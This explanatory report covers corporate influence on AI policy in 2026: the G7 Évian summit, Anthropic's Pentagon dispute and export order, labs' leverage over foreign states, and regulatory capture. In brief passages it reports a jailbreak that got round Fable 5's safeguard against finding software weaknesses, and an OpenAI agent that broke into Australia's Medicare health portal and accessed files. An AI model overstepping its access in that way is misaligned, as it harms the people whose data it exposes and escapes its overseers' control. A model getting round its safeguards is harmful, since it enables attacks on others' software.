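People outside the room lose the chance to influence the agenda or dispute what the guests say. MediaShift (2011) reported that thirty-six non-governmental organisations complained about how the organisers had run the e-G8 and about their own lack of representation. EDRi's *G8 and e-G8 Summit on Internet freedom* lists a response from that time which accused the G8 of failing to recognise the importance of human rights. The declaration, however, says that the internet can help to promote human rights and calls for respect for them as part of the framework for applying the internet's principles.

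The reported guests at the Évian lunch included no trade union, consumer group or human rights organisation. The leaders could hear Mensch disagree with the American labs about who should set standards. They were less likely to hear the case for a measure that all the companies might oppose, such as stricter liability, or to hear anyone challenge a claim that a safeguard was impractical. Brookings wants civil society to take part in setting any standards that follow.

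The G7 Research Group's list of participants includes the leaders of four poorer countries, Brazil, Egypt, India and Kenya, as partners, along with South Korea's. Of the five, only India had a company among the reported guests. Most developing countries were not represented, though standards and access rules that the G7 adopts could affect which models they can use and at what price. Agathe Demarais of the European Council on Foreign Relations told Fortune (2026) that G7 pledges to include developing economies were unlikely to attract much American interest, if any.

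### What the photograph can establish

A photograph of the lunch shows who was in the room and who sat near whom. It suggests that Macron and Trump were content to be seen with the executives. It does not show who asked for the meeting, what anyone requested, or what a leader would have done otherwise.

Even what the seating suggests about rank depends on which people the viewer notices. The Axios article highlights the executives on either side of Trump and Macron. The caption under Brookings' photograph also names South Korea's president, Germany's chancellor, the American secretary of state and the president of the European Council.

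Drafts of the leaders' texts are better evidence of influence than a seat at the summit, because changes in wording can be dated. The day before the lunch, Al Jazeera, citing Bloomberg, described a draft that covered AI's opportunities and risks, particularly in finance, and called for closer coordination. The paragraph the leaders adopted does the same, so its substance was probably settled before the executives' lunch.

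## Who prevails when an AI company and its own government collide?

A lab's own government can stop its exports, shut it out of public contracts and prosecute its staff. In 2026 the US government came into open conflict with Anthropic twice. In February the company refused a demand from the Pentagon, which moved to cut it off as a supplier, and Anthropic sued in March. In June the company received an export order and switched off its two newest models for every customer the same day. The government largely succeeded in making Anthropic stop doing things but had less success in making it supply them.

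### The contract and the two refusals

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts the history of the dispute, most of which neither side contests. The Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

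The department used a special version of Claude called Claude Gov. Its usage policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a human making the decision. Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

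In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two bans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, so the demand applied to other companies too.

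Amodei gave the department practical reasons for the two bans. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill people without supervision, and that in surveillance it might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He also thought existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible in surveillance, so "lawful" was too weak a limit. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

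The government's case was mainly about who should decide. An elected president answers for military operations, while Congress and the courts determine what is lawful. A supplier that adds its own limits claims a share of that authority, even if the limits are sensible. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, also described a practical worry. He told the court that at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits, a call no commander would want an operation to depend on.

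The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If that is true, the two sides disagreed more about who had the final say than about any operation the department was planning.

### From ultimatum to blacklist

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called the company's concerns understandable, but said that the department had many other vendors and that none of them would ever hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the department, its partners or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without the restrictions.

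In the bargaining model, the other vendors gave the Pentagon a good fallback, and the threats would make Anthropic's fallback worse. Without the threats, the Pentagon had little to bargain with, because the agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, less than 0.2% of the $65 billion in annualised revenue that Anthropic had reportedly passed by the end of July.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, saying the company "cannot in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted. The next afternoon President Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have stopped Amazon and Google, both military contractors,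 from selling Anthropic the computing power it needs to run Claude for anyone.

Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March under two laws. The first, from 2010, lets him exclude a supplier from sensitive military computer systems because of a risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert them. He must first consult officials, decide in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and notify Congress. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, lets executive agencies exclude a risky supplier from contracts and subcontracts.

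Michael gave the department's reasons in a four-page memo dated three days after Hegseth had announced the result. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, and that the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" had increased the risk. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

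### Two laws, two rulings

Challenges under the 2018 law go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. It petitioned that court under the 2018 law and sued in San Francisco over the president's order, Hegseth's post and the designation under the older law.

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked all three on 26 March. She wrote that the government's stated reasons were probably "pretextual" and its real motive retaliation, according to Breaking Defense (2026). But her order did not require the department to use Claude or stop it from switching to other suppliers (Lin, 2026).

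The government retreated from its broadest claims. It argued that the posts by Trump and Hegseth had no legal standing, according to Axios' *Judge temporarily blocks Pentagon's ban on Anthropic* (2026). *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, from the law firm Wiley, lists further concessions about the older law. Military contractors could use Claude for other customers and, under a general licence, to write software for a national security system. At a later hearing, a government lawyer told Lin that the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic was "no longer in case", according to courtroom notes by the legal publication Lawfare.

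On 27 August Lin, of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Lin held that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, had given it no chance to answer the accusations beforehand and had misused the 2010 law, but rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

Anthropic prevailed on the technical evidence because the government did not dispute it. Once the department installs a Claude model, the company cannot alter it or shut it down, and the department tests each new version before using it. The government then argued that Anthropic might hide something harmful in a future version. Lin replied that the department had no particular reason to expect this, and that it had conceded the technology itself was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

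She also thought that Hegseth had contradicted himself. Days before he called Anthropic a danger, he had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated the company as essential to national security. That argument is weaker than it looks, because a supplier can be both essential and unreliable. Michael's email of 4 March is harder to explain, because an official who feared sabotage would be unlikely to have been close to signing a new contract.

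The appeals court in Washington sided with the government. On 8 April it declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 law during the case. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference with military procurement during a war. On 25 September the court ruled two to one against Anthropic. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called the ruling a victory for Trump and the Pentagon.

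The two rulings can both stand because the laws differ. The 2010 law refers to an adversary, while the majority in Washington held that the 2018 law requires no bad motive. The judges wrote that what counts is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the 2018 law also required malice.

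The majority also held the government to a less demanding standard. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that Hegseth's decision only had to be reasonable, and that the judges resolved doubts about the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake. As evidence, the judges cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency and Anthropic's claim that a potential military operation would break its terms of use.

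The refusal at the agency apparently happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Lin found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem and that nothing suggested malice. Both readings are fair. An unintended refusal can still get people killed in combat, but every lab trains its models to refuse some requests, so the majority's reasoning could justify excluding almost any lab.

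Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are limited evidence for a forecast.

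For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. The September ruling does not bar other federal agencies from buying Claude.

### What each side gained and lost

In the first week, the Treasury, the State Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission moved to cut off Claude. More than a hundred business customers wrote to Anthropic, worried about the government's measures, and one partner switched its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a rival model. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50 to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

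A company suing for relief has reason to overestimate the harm, and Lin blocked most of the measures after four weeks, so the forecast was never properly tested. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue grew in the spring. Lin answered that this was weak evidence about harm from measures she had already stopped. Investors provided clearer evidence in November. They bought a record amount of Anthropic's shares while the September ruling was in force, so they evidently thought the company could do without the Pentagon.

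Rival labs made it easier for the government to break with Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the department saying it would cut ties with Anthropic. In a leaked memo, Amodei reportedly dismissed the safeguards in that agreement as "safety theater". Yet employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. So did four technology trade associations, which have an interest in limiting what the government can do to any supplier.

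Anthropic's technology also gave other parts of the government a reason to keep talking to it, since an agency that wants the best tool for cybersecurity may not share Hegseth's priorities. In April the company announced a programme that used Mythos, its new model, to find and fix weaknesses in software. Ten days later Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together. The US District Court for the Northern District of California cites news reports that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, began using Mythos around this time.

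The Pentagon never got Claude without restrictions, and it chose to give up a model that American forces were using in operations in Iran. It kept the power to exclude Anthropic, but its lawyers abandoned the boycott that Hegseth had announced. Anthropic kept its two bans but lost its military business, having already conceded most of its other restrictions. It couldn't get the Pentagon to accept those bans in a new contract, or persuade the court in Washington to lift the designation. Anthropic could withstand the consequences of refusing because of Lin's rulings and its other customers, and the Pentagon could manage without Claude because it had OpenAI and other vendors.

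Anthropic showed that it could resist, but not that it had political leverage. The department kept its "any lawful use" policy and looked for suppliers that would accept it.

### The June export order

On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), a press release, names the Department of Commerce as the issuer.

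The government used an export control directive. American export rules cover technology as well as goods, and generally treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. Such an order can therefore apply inside a company's own offices. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls to restrict foreigners' access to frontier models.

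The government cited national security but gave the company no specifics. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* reports that Anthropic understood the concern to be a "jailbreak", a way around a safeguard meant to stop people from using Fable 5 to find weaknesses in software. If so, one reason for the restrictions was the same ability that had drawn federal agencies to Anthropic in April.

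CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the directive did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic still switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. This made the order more costly to American businesses, which may have put some pressure on Washington to end it. Anthropic need not have intended this, since few online services know their users' citizenship.

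There is a reasonable case for the order. If a jailbreak let anyone use Fable 5 to look for flaws in banks or power grids, waiting for a public hearing could have given attackers days or weeks to exploit it. Export controls work quickly, and officials may have had intelligence they could not share. But nationality is a crude test, because an American criminal can use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign one.

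Anthropic objected to the government's method, but did not deny that the government should be able to block an unsafe model. It wanted a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A company may also be unable to fix a problem if it does not know what the government has found.

The suspension reportedly lasted about 18 days, which would put its end around 30 June. Who gave way depends on the terms on which it ended, and accounts from the first few days cannot establish those. If the government lifted the order after Anthropic strengthened the safeguard, the company conceded what the government apparently wanted. If the government lifted it without conditions, pressure from customers or allied governments becomes a more likely explanation.

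Amazon's part is also uncertain. It invested in Anthropic and sells cloud services to the government, so it could have had reasons to argue for either strictness or leniency. If the *Wall Street Journal* was right that Amazon influenced how Washington applied the restrictions, that would be influence by one of Anthropic's shareholders, not by Anthropic itself.

During the suspension, Anthropic lost sales of its newest models and could not get a full explanation of the order. The government visibly lost little beyond some goodwill among allies. Anthropic complied before any court could consider the order, and customers who needed a replacement could use models from OpenAI or Google, which the order did not cover.

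### The government's instruments

The two disputes went differently partly because the government used different laws. Ending a contract takes away a company's revenue but leaves it free to sell elsewhere. An export order prohibits the sale, and anyone who wilfully breaks American export law risks prison. The main export control statute also exempts most decisions under it from the ordinary rules for challenging agencies in court, although constitutional claims remain possible. Anthropic could refuse Hegseth and sue, but its executives might have faced prosecution if it had defied the June order.

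| Instrument | What it allows | Use against Anthropic in 2026 | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of supplier | The government buys from somebody else | Used | Procurement rules; the government must find a substitute |
| Supply chain exclusion | The Pentagon keeps a firm out of its contracts and subcontracts | Used, under two laws | Lin struck down one use; the appeals court upheld the other |
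| Boycott by contractors | Military suppliers must cut all ties with the firm | Announced, then abandoned | Lin found no legal basis for it |
| Export controls | The government forbids foreigners' access to a technology | Used in June | Weak review by courts; high cost to exporters and allies |
| Defense Production Act | The president makes a firm accept and prioritise defence orders | Threatened | Unclear how far it reaches into contract terms |
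| Investigation and prosecution | The government demands documents, brings charges and seeks penalties | Threatened | Prosecutors need evidence that someone broke a law |

The Defense Production Act is the only one of these instruments designed to make a company supply something, so its use would have been the most revealing. Congress passed it in 1950, during the Korean War, and Trump invoked it in 2020 to make General Motors produce ventilators. It works best when a factory already makes the product, or can, and the government wants its orders filled first. Using it to remove two clauses from a software contract would have been more unusual, and a court might have blocked it. If the government had also wanted Claude retrained, it would have needed Anthropic's engineers to cooperate.

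In a post on 27 February, Trump threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences", but only if it did not help during the phase-out. The company had already offered to help with a handover, so he was demanding something it was apparently willing to do. The threat may still have served as a warning to other companies.

### How far one company's experience generalises

The two disputes show that a frontier lab can refuse its own military and stay in business, as Anthropic did, and that a government can still constrain the most advanced labs. Washington's intervention cut off worldwide access to two frontier models within a day, although it had asked for less.

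They are much weaker evidence of how often either thing would happen, because Anthropic is an unusual company. Its founders control half the vote and can put a principle ahead of a contract, and most of its customers are outside the government. A lab that depended on military contracts, or whose owner had another business that did, might have accepted the Pentagon's terms in the autumn. Musk's SpaceX, for example, is a major government contractor.

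Open disputes are also a biased sample, because there is no lawsuit to study when a lab quietly drops a restriction or an official quietly drops a demand. Hegseth said that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns. They may have agreed with him, or they may have shared the concerns and decided not to mention them, which would suggest that the Pentagon had a great deal of power over them.

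Politics may matter as much as law. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and in his memo, Amodei reportedly blamed the company's treatment partly on its failure to support the president. A lab with better connections could refuse the same demands and be treated less harshly. A later administration would have the same laws and might dislike a different lab.

ECAEF's prediction that the dispute will affect every later negotiation remains plausible but unproven. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 people working at major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage open debate. Neither statement shows that fear has led a company to concede anything. The terms that other labs proposed to the Pentagon before and after 27 February 2026 would be better evidence, especially if a lab that had asked for limits stopped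 asking.

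## What leverage do the companies have over foreign governments?

The US Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a June order, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). No other government could have done that to an American lab. A foreign state can fine the lab, refuse to buy from it or block its service, but the lab's staff, models and most of its computers are usually outside that state's territory.

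A government can win concessions from an AI company by blocking its product. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company took ChatGPT offline in Italy. It restored the service four weeks later, after telling users more about how it used their data and giving them a way to object. Italians had to do without ChatGPT in the meantime, and a government whose own ministries relied on it would find such an order much harder to give.

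A foreign state can lose access to a model because the lab chooses to stop supplying it or because the US government forbids the lab to supply it. Users notice no difference, but the lab gains bargaining power only from its own freedom to withhold the model.

### The lab's decision and Washington's

Technology companies have cut off government customers before. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) cites Microsoft, which ended an Israeli military unit's access to a cloud service in 2025. Microsoft was enforcing its terms of use after press reports about surveillance of Palestinians, and it did not ask Israel to change a law.

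Facebook came closer to using withdrawal as leverage. In February 2021 it blocked news in Australia for about a week while parliament considered a bill to make platforms pay publishers. The government made a real concession by changing the bill so that platforms could more easily avoid its strictest provisions if they made their own deals with publishers. Parliament still passed the bill, and Facebook restored the news. There is no well-documented case of a frontier lab doing the same.

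Washington's power is better documented than the companies'. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, the EU negotiated an agreement with Anthropic in early June 2026 to give ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos 5. The Commerce Department's order came soon afterwards, and the EU could not count on the model even though Anthropic had agreed to provide it.

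Washington's veto weakens the lab's bargaining position. In the earlier example, access was worth 100 to a state with no other supplier, and the lab could charge 65. If the state thinks there is a one-in-five chance that Washington will cut off its access and leave it with nothing, the access is worth only 80, and the price drops to 55. A lab could recover some of that loss by persuading customers that it had Washington's approval.

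### What the deals commit each side to

When OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries in May 2025, it said it would coordinate the programme with the US government. It offered to help other countries build data centres and to supply versions of ChatGPT adapted to their languages and public services. In return, partner countries would help pay for the work and invest in Stargate, OpenAI's infrastructure project in the United States.

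The table compares the main agreements.

| Agreement | What the company offered | What the government offered | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Britain, February 2025 | Help in finding uses for Claude in public services | To explore those uses | Not legally binding |
| Stargate UAE, May 2025 | To run a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi with Oracle | Matching investment in American AI infrastructure | Private contracts; the chips need American export licences |
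| OpenAI and Britain, July 2025 | To explore investing in data centres and share technical information | To look for uses in areas such as justice, defence and education | Not legally binding |
| Stargate Norway, July 2025 | To buy computing from the site | Two private firms, Aker and Nscale, are the builders | Private contracts |
| Google DeepMind and Britain, December 2025 | An automated materials laboratory in 2026 and priority access to scientific models | To explore uses in education and government | Not legally binding |

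The Emirates made the most expensive promise, but two months earlier they had told the White House that they would invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. OpenAI may therefore have redirected money they had already pledged rather than won a new concession. The Emirates also needed permission to import the chips, and only the US government, not OpenAI, could grant it. The partners planned to open the first 200 megawatts, a fifth of the planned capacity, in 2026.

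OpenAI's promise to Norway was vaguer. Yew and colleagues quote its announcement that the partners would "work to provide priority access" for Norwegian start-ups and researchers, with surplus capacity going to users elsewhere in northern Europe. Because the partners promised only to work towards priority access, a Norwegian university could not sue if it didn't receive it.

In Britain, the companies' leverage is clearest in model testing. Henry de Zoete, director of the AI Security Institute, told a parliamentary committee in September 2026 that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. But it did not get Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, which the company said was available only to "a set of U.S. organizations", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. Labs submit models voluntarily, so Britain had no right to demand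 access.

At first it was unclear who had made that decision. According to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, Bloomberg had reported that Anthropic withheld the model without explaining why. Politico then revealed that the White House had asked both labs to keep new models from the British testers until American officials had reviewed them. A senior official told Politico this was "because they're American companies". Without that disclosure, observers could easily have mistaken the refusal for a show of strength by Anthropic.

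Washington dropped the request in October, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). Britain could then receive early access again, but only if the labs were willing to give it.

None of the British agreements shows that a lab changed government policy. The government already wanted AI in public services before it signed them, and the agreements left it free to buy from anyone. A lab could gain leverage later if officials built their work around its product. Yew and colleagues point out that companies also train the people who will use their systems, as OpenAI does through ChatGPT Edu in Estonia. A country may end up with many skilled users of one company's tools and few people who could replace those tools.

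### Europe's reaction to the June order

The order made no exception for allies that share intelligence with the United States (The News International, *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?*, 2026). European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that emergency measures should "not be discriminatory against partners" and that the episode showed why Europe needed more technological sovereignty. French research minister Philippe Baptiste warned that an American "kill switch" threatened progress in mathematics and advanced science.

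The immediate damage was probably smaller than such words suggest. Older Claude models, including Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6, stayed available, according to Techzine's *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models*. Of the two suspended models, Anthropic had released Fable 5 only three days before the order, as RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes, and had never released Mythos 5 to the public. Few laboratories can have depended on either, although IO+'s *US lifts ban on Anthropic AI models in Europe* (2026) claims that many research institutions had already built both into their work. Europeans had more reason to worry about a similar order covering a model they had used for years.

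European researchers quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* disagreed about the remedy. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin said Europe must develop and run capable models of its own. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wanted an "Airbus moment", a joint investment on the scale of the European aircraft maker. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete with models like Mythos. He proposed securing access through contracts tied to data-centre investments and backed by credible threats of trade retaliation.

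Röttger's proposal deals with both risks. A contract can stop a lab from withdrawing, and he adds the trade threats because a contract is little use against an American security order. The threats depend on Europe being willing to carry them out, but its leaders showed little desire for a confrontation. Ursula von der Leyen told the G7 leaders and executives at Évian that Europe and the US "need to be strong partners in AI", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'*. In late June the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain agreement, while Washington was still restricting their access, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

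EU countries were more reluctant in November, when Washington tried to widen Pax Silica into an economic security pact. According to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026), they objected to vague definitions, the term "superintelligence" and the risk to their freedom to regulate. The loss of Claude was not among the reported objections. Ten countries, including Britain and the Emirates but no EU member, signed the resulting San Francisco Declaration, according to Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026).

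### What became of "trusted partners"

Delegates raised the "trusted partners" scheme with the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, around the summit's opening dinner, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). They had not settled whether the partners would be countries or companies. The choice mattered because a government could have decided which of its own hospitals and banks used a model if its country was the trusted partner, but it would not have controlled permission that Washington gave directly to a company.

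Nine days after the summit ended, Lutnick issued a letter exempting "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the exemption also covered these partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. The allies had hoped to regain access, but the first announced beneficiaries were, by Anthropic's description, American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

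The US government lifted the restrictions around the end of June. IO+ reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in its models, coordinate current and future releases with the government, and report malicious activity to it. European customers regained access through this deal, and no European government is reported to have taken part in it.

Foreign governments still have no published rule for how to qualify for access to frontier models. According to RUSI, the executive order of 2 June lets the US government preview new models before any other trusted partner, and a classified threshold determines which models are covered. The administration reportedly finished the detailed framework in August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress. Mythos 5.1 went only to American organisations in September. The San Francisco Declaration proposed working groups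 on subjects such as adoption, supply chains and security, but none specifically on access to frontier models.

### How much independence to buy

Sovereign AI would reduce both risks, but it is expensive, and few countries could have all of it. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, treat it as a matter of degree. Both work for the consultancy Accenture, though they write in a personal capacity. In their model, a government divides a budget among data, computing, models and what they call norms, meaning local languages and values. Together these produce a sovereignty score, S. The government also chooses how open to be to foreign technology, O, from 0 (none) to 1 (fully connected). With some of their symbols combined, it tries to make this sum as large as possible:

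W = αS + (1 − α)g ln(1 + kO) − rO

Here α is the weight the government puts on sovereignty, g and k describe the gains from openness, and r is the perceived cost of being exposed to foreigners. Each extra step towards openness brings a smaller gain than the last, while the cost rises steadily. The best level is where the next gain equals the next cost:

O = (1 − α)g/r − 1/k

In a hypothetical case with α = 0.5, g = 1, k = 4 and r = 0.5, the best level of openness is 0.75. If an event like the June order doubles r to 1, the best level falls to 0.25. Even a short interruption can therefore give a government good reason to change its plans sharply, if it changes the government's view of future risk.

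The model has two weaknesses. It treats sovereignty and openness as separate, although most countries would have to build their "sovereign" computing from American chips. It also uses a single term, r, for both the lab's decisions and Washington's. Buying from a second American lab protects a ministry against the first lab's decisions, but not against a US government order covering both labs. To protect itself against such an order, the ministry needs a non-American supplier or an open-weight model running on computers it controls.

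### Mistral and the French state

Mistral markets itself as a solution to that problem. Its customers can run its models on their own servers under European law, and no American executive or official can switch those copies off. That argument became easier to make after June 2026, but the French state had backed the company long before then.

France's state investment bank, Bpifrance, owns shares in Mistral. Cédric O, a former digital minister, advised the company from its early days and held shares in it. In February 2025 Macron urged television viewers to download Mistral's chatbot, Le Chat, instead of ChatGPT. In January 2026 the armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that lets the forces and several public research bodies use Mistral's models on French infrastructure. Mistral has also worked with Helsing, a German defence company, on AI for military systems.

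Mistral's closeness to the French government makes it hard to establish how much the company influenced policy. France has promoted national champions in computing since the 1960s, so its government might have backed any promising French lab. Mistral opposed strict rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act, but French ministers also opposed them, for industrial reasons of their own.

Under the bargaining model, Mistral has some leverage over a ministry that insists on a European supplier, because the ministry has few others to turn to. But Mistral's alternatives are also poor. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen said in The Decoder's collection that Mistral had "fallen far behind" over the past two years. It probably needs the state's business and endorsement more than OpenAI needs any one government's. A ministry could also keep using many of Mistral's models after a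 quarrel, because Mistral publishes their weights. A concession that France made to Mistral but refused to comparable firms would be better evidence of leverage.

Even with Mistral, France still depends on the United States, because the company relies on Nvidia's chips and has American investors. An American export ban could stop Mistral from buying new chips, but could not easily disable those already running in France. A ban would therefore affect France more slowly and less completely than losing access to a model rented from a Californian company.

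### The obsolescing bargain, from oil to AI

The idea of the obsolescing bargain goes back to *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), by the American economist Raymond Vernon. It describes how a foreign investor loses bargaining power once it has built something it cannot move. A host state offers generous terms at first partly because nobody knows whether the project will succeed. It can demand more once the project works and local officials have learned how the business runs.

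Suppose a data centre costs 100 to build and will earn 160 over its life after running costs. Before construction, the host government can take at most 60, because the investor won't build at a loss. If the investor could recover only 30 by removing and selling the equipment once the centre is open, it will stay as long as it keeps more than 30, so the host could then take almost 130. Investors ask for guarantees because they know this.

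Saudi Arabia followed Vernon's pattern with the American-owned oil company Aramco. The Saudi government secured half the profits in 1950, bought a quarter of the company in 1973 and owned all of it by 1980. Iran tried to move faster and passed a law nationalising its British-run oil industry in 1951. Western companies kept Iranian oil off the market, and in 1953 Britain, the oil company's home state, and the United States backed a coup that removed Iran's prime minister.

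Yew and colleagues write that even after successful nationalisation, oil states still depended on foreign expertise because companies had mostly taught local workers to operate particular machines, while research and engineering stayed abroad. They see a similar problem in AI, where Nvidia's NeMo tools for building models are open source, but using them in a finished product requires a licence that starts at $4,500 per chip per year. Aramco, now Saudi-owned, scores its suppliers on local training, research and wages, and Yew and colleagues suggest that governments could measure technology transfer in AI in a similar way.

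Vernon's theory partly fits data centres. A host government can tax a data centre or ration its electricity, but it would gain less by seizing one than governments gained by seizing oilfields. An oilfield can produce for decades, while AI chips lose much of their value within a few years, and taking the computers would not give the government the lab's model. Someone other than the lab may also have paid for the data centre. At Stargate Norway, OpenAI planned to be a customer, so a higher tax would fall first on the investors, Aker and Nscale.

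A hosted model reverses the pattern the theory describes. The lab doesn't need to own anything in the country, and would mainly lose sales by leaving. The government, however, puts money and effort into the system, so its bargaining position may weaken over time unless it keeps a second model ready.

Yew and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is also limited because oil companies sought a resource the host already had, whereas AI companies claim to bring it with them. Any country with land and enough electricity can bid for a data centre, while only countries with oil could compete for Aramco. This wider competition favours the companies until suitable sites become scarce.

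### Australia calls OpenAI to account

A state can also make demands of a lab that has harmed it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a health data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public insurance scheme, and accessed files, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. Australian officials disclosed the breach in September, and it became the subject of a parliamentary inquiry.

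A parliamentary inquiry can obtain testimony and documents that a company would rather keep private, and it can recommend new laws, but it has little power to compel a foreign firm to cooperate. The Australian parliament can fine a company only A$25,000 for contempt and cannot practically force a witness to come from California. OpenAI has other reasons to cooperate, because it wants Australian customers and would look evasive if it refused.

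A legislature's power over a foreign company can depend on who is in the country, as Facebook's experience in Britain shows. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg repeatedly declined to appear before a House of Commons committee, and it could not make him. But when the head of an American software firm that was suing Facebook visited London, the committee compelled him to hand over internal Facebook documents he had with him. It published many the following month.

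## What does research find about corporate influence on AI policy?

Researchers rarely see internal documents like those the House of Commons committee published in 2018. Most studies of corporate influence on AI policy rely on public documents, such as hearing transcripts, written comments and lobbying reports, or on interviews with people close to the policy process. Researchers can learn much more from these sources about what companies try to do than about whether it works.

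### What would prove capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry causes a lasting shift in its regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. A rule is not capture just because it suits the industry. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter makes that point in his work on detecting capture, which Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) apply to AI in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) likewise count a policy outcome as capture only if it harms the public interest and industry influence produced it. A law that companies helped to write is therefore not capture if it serves the public interest.

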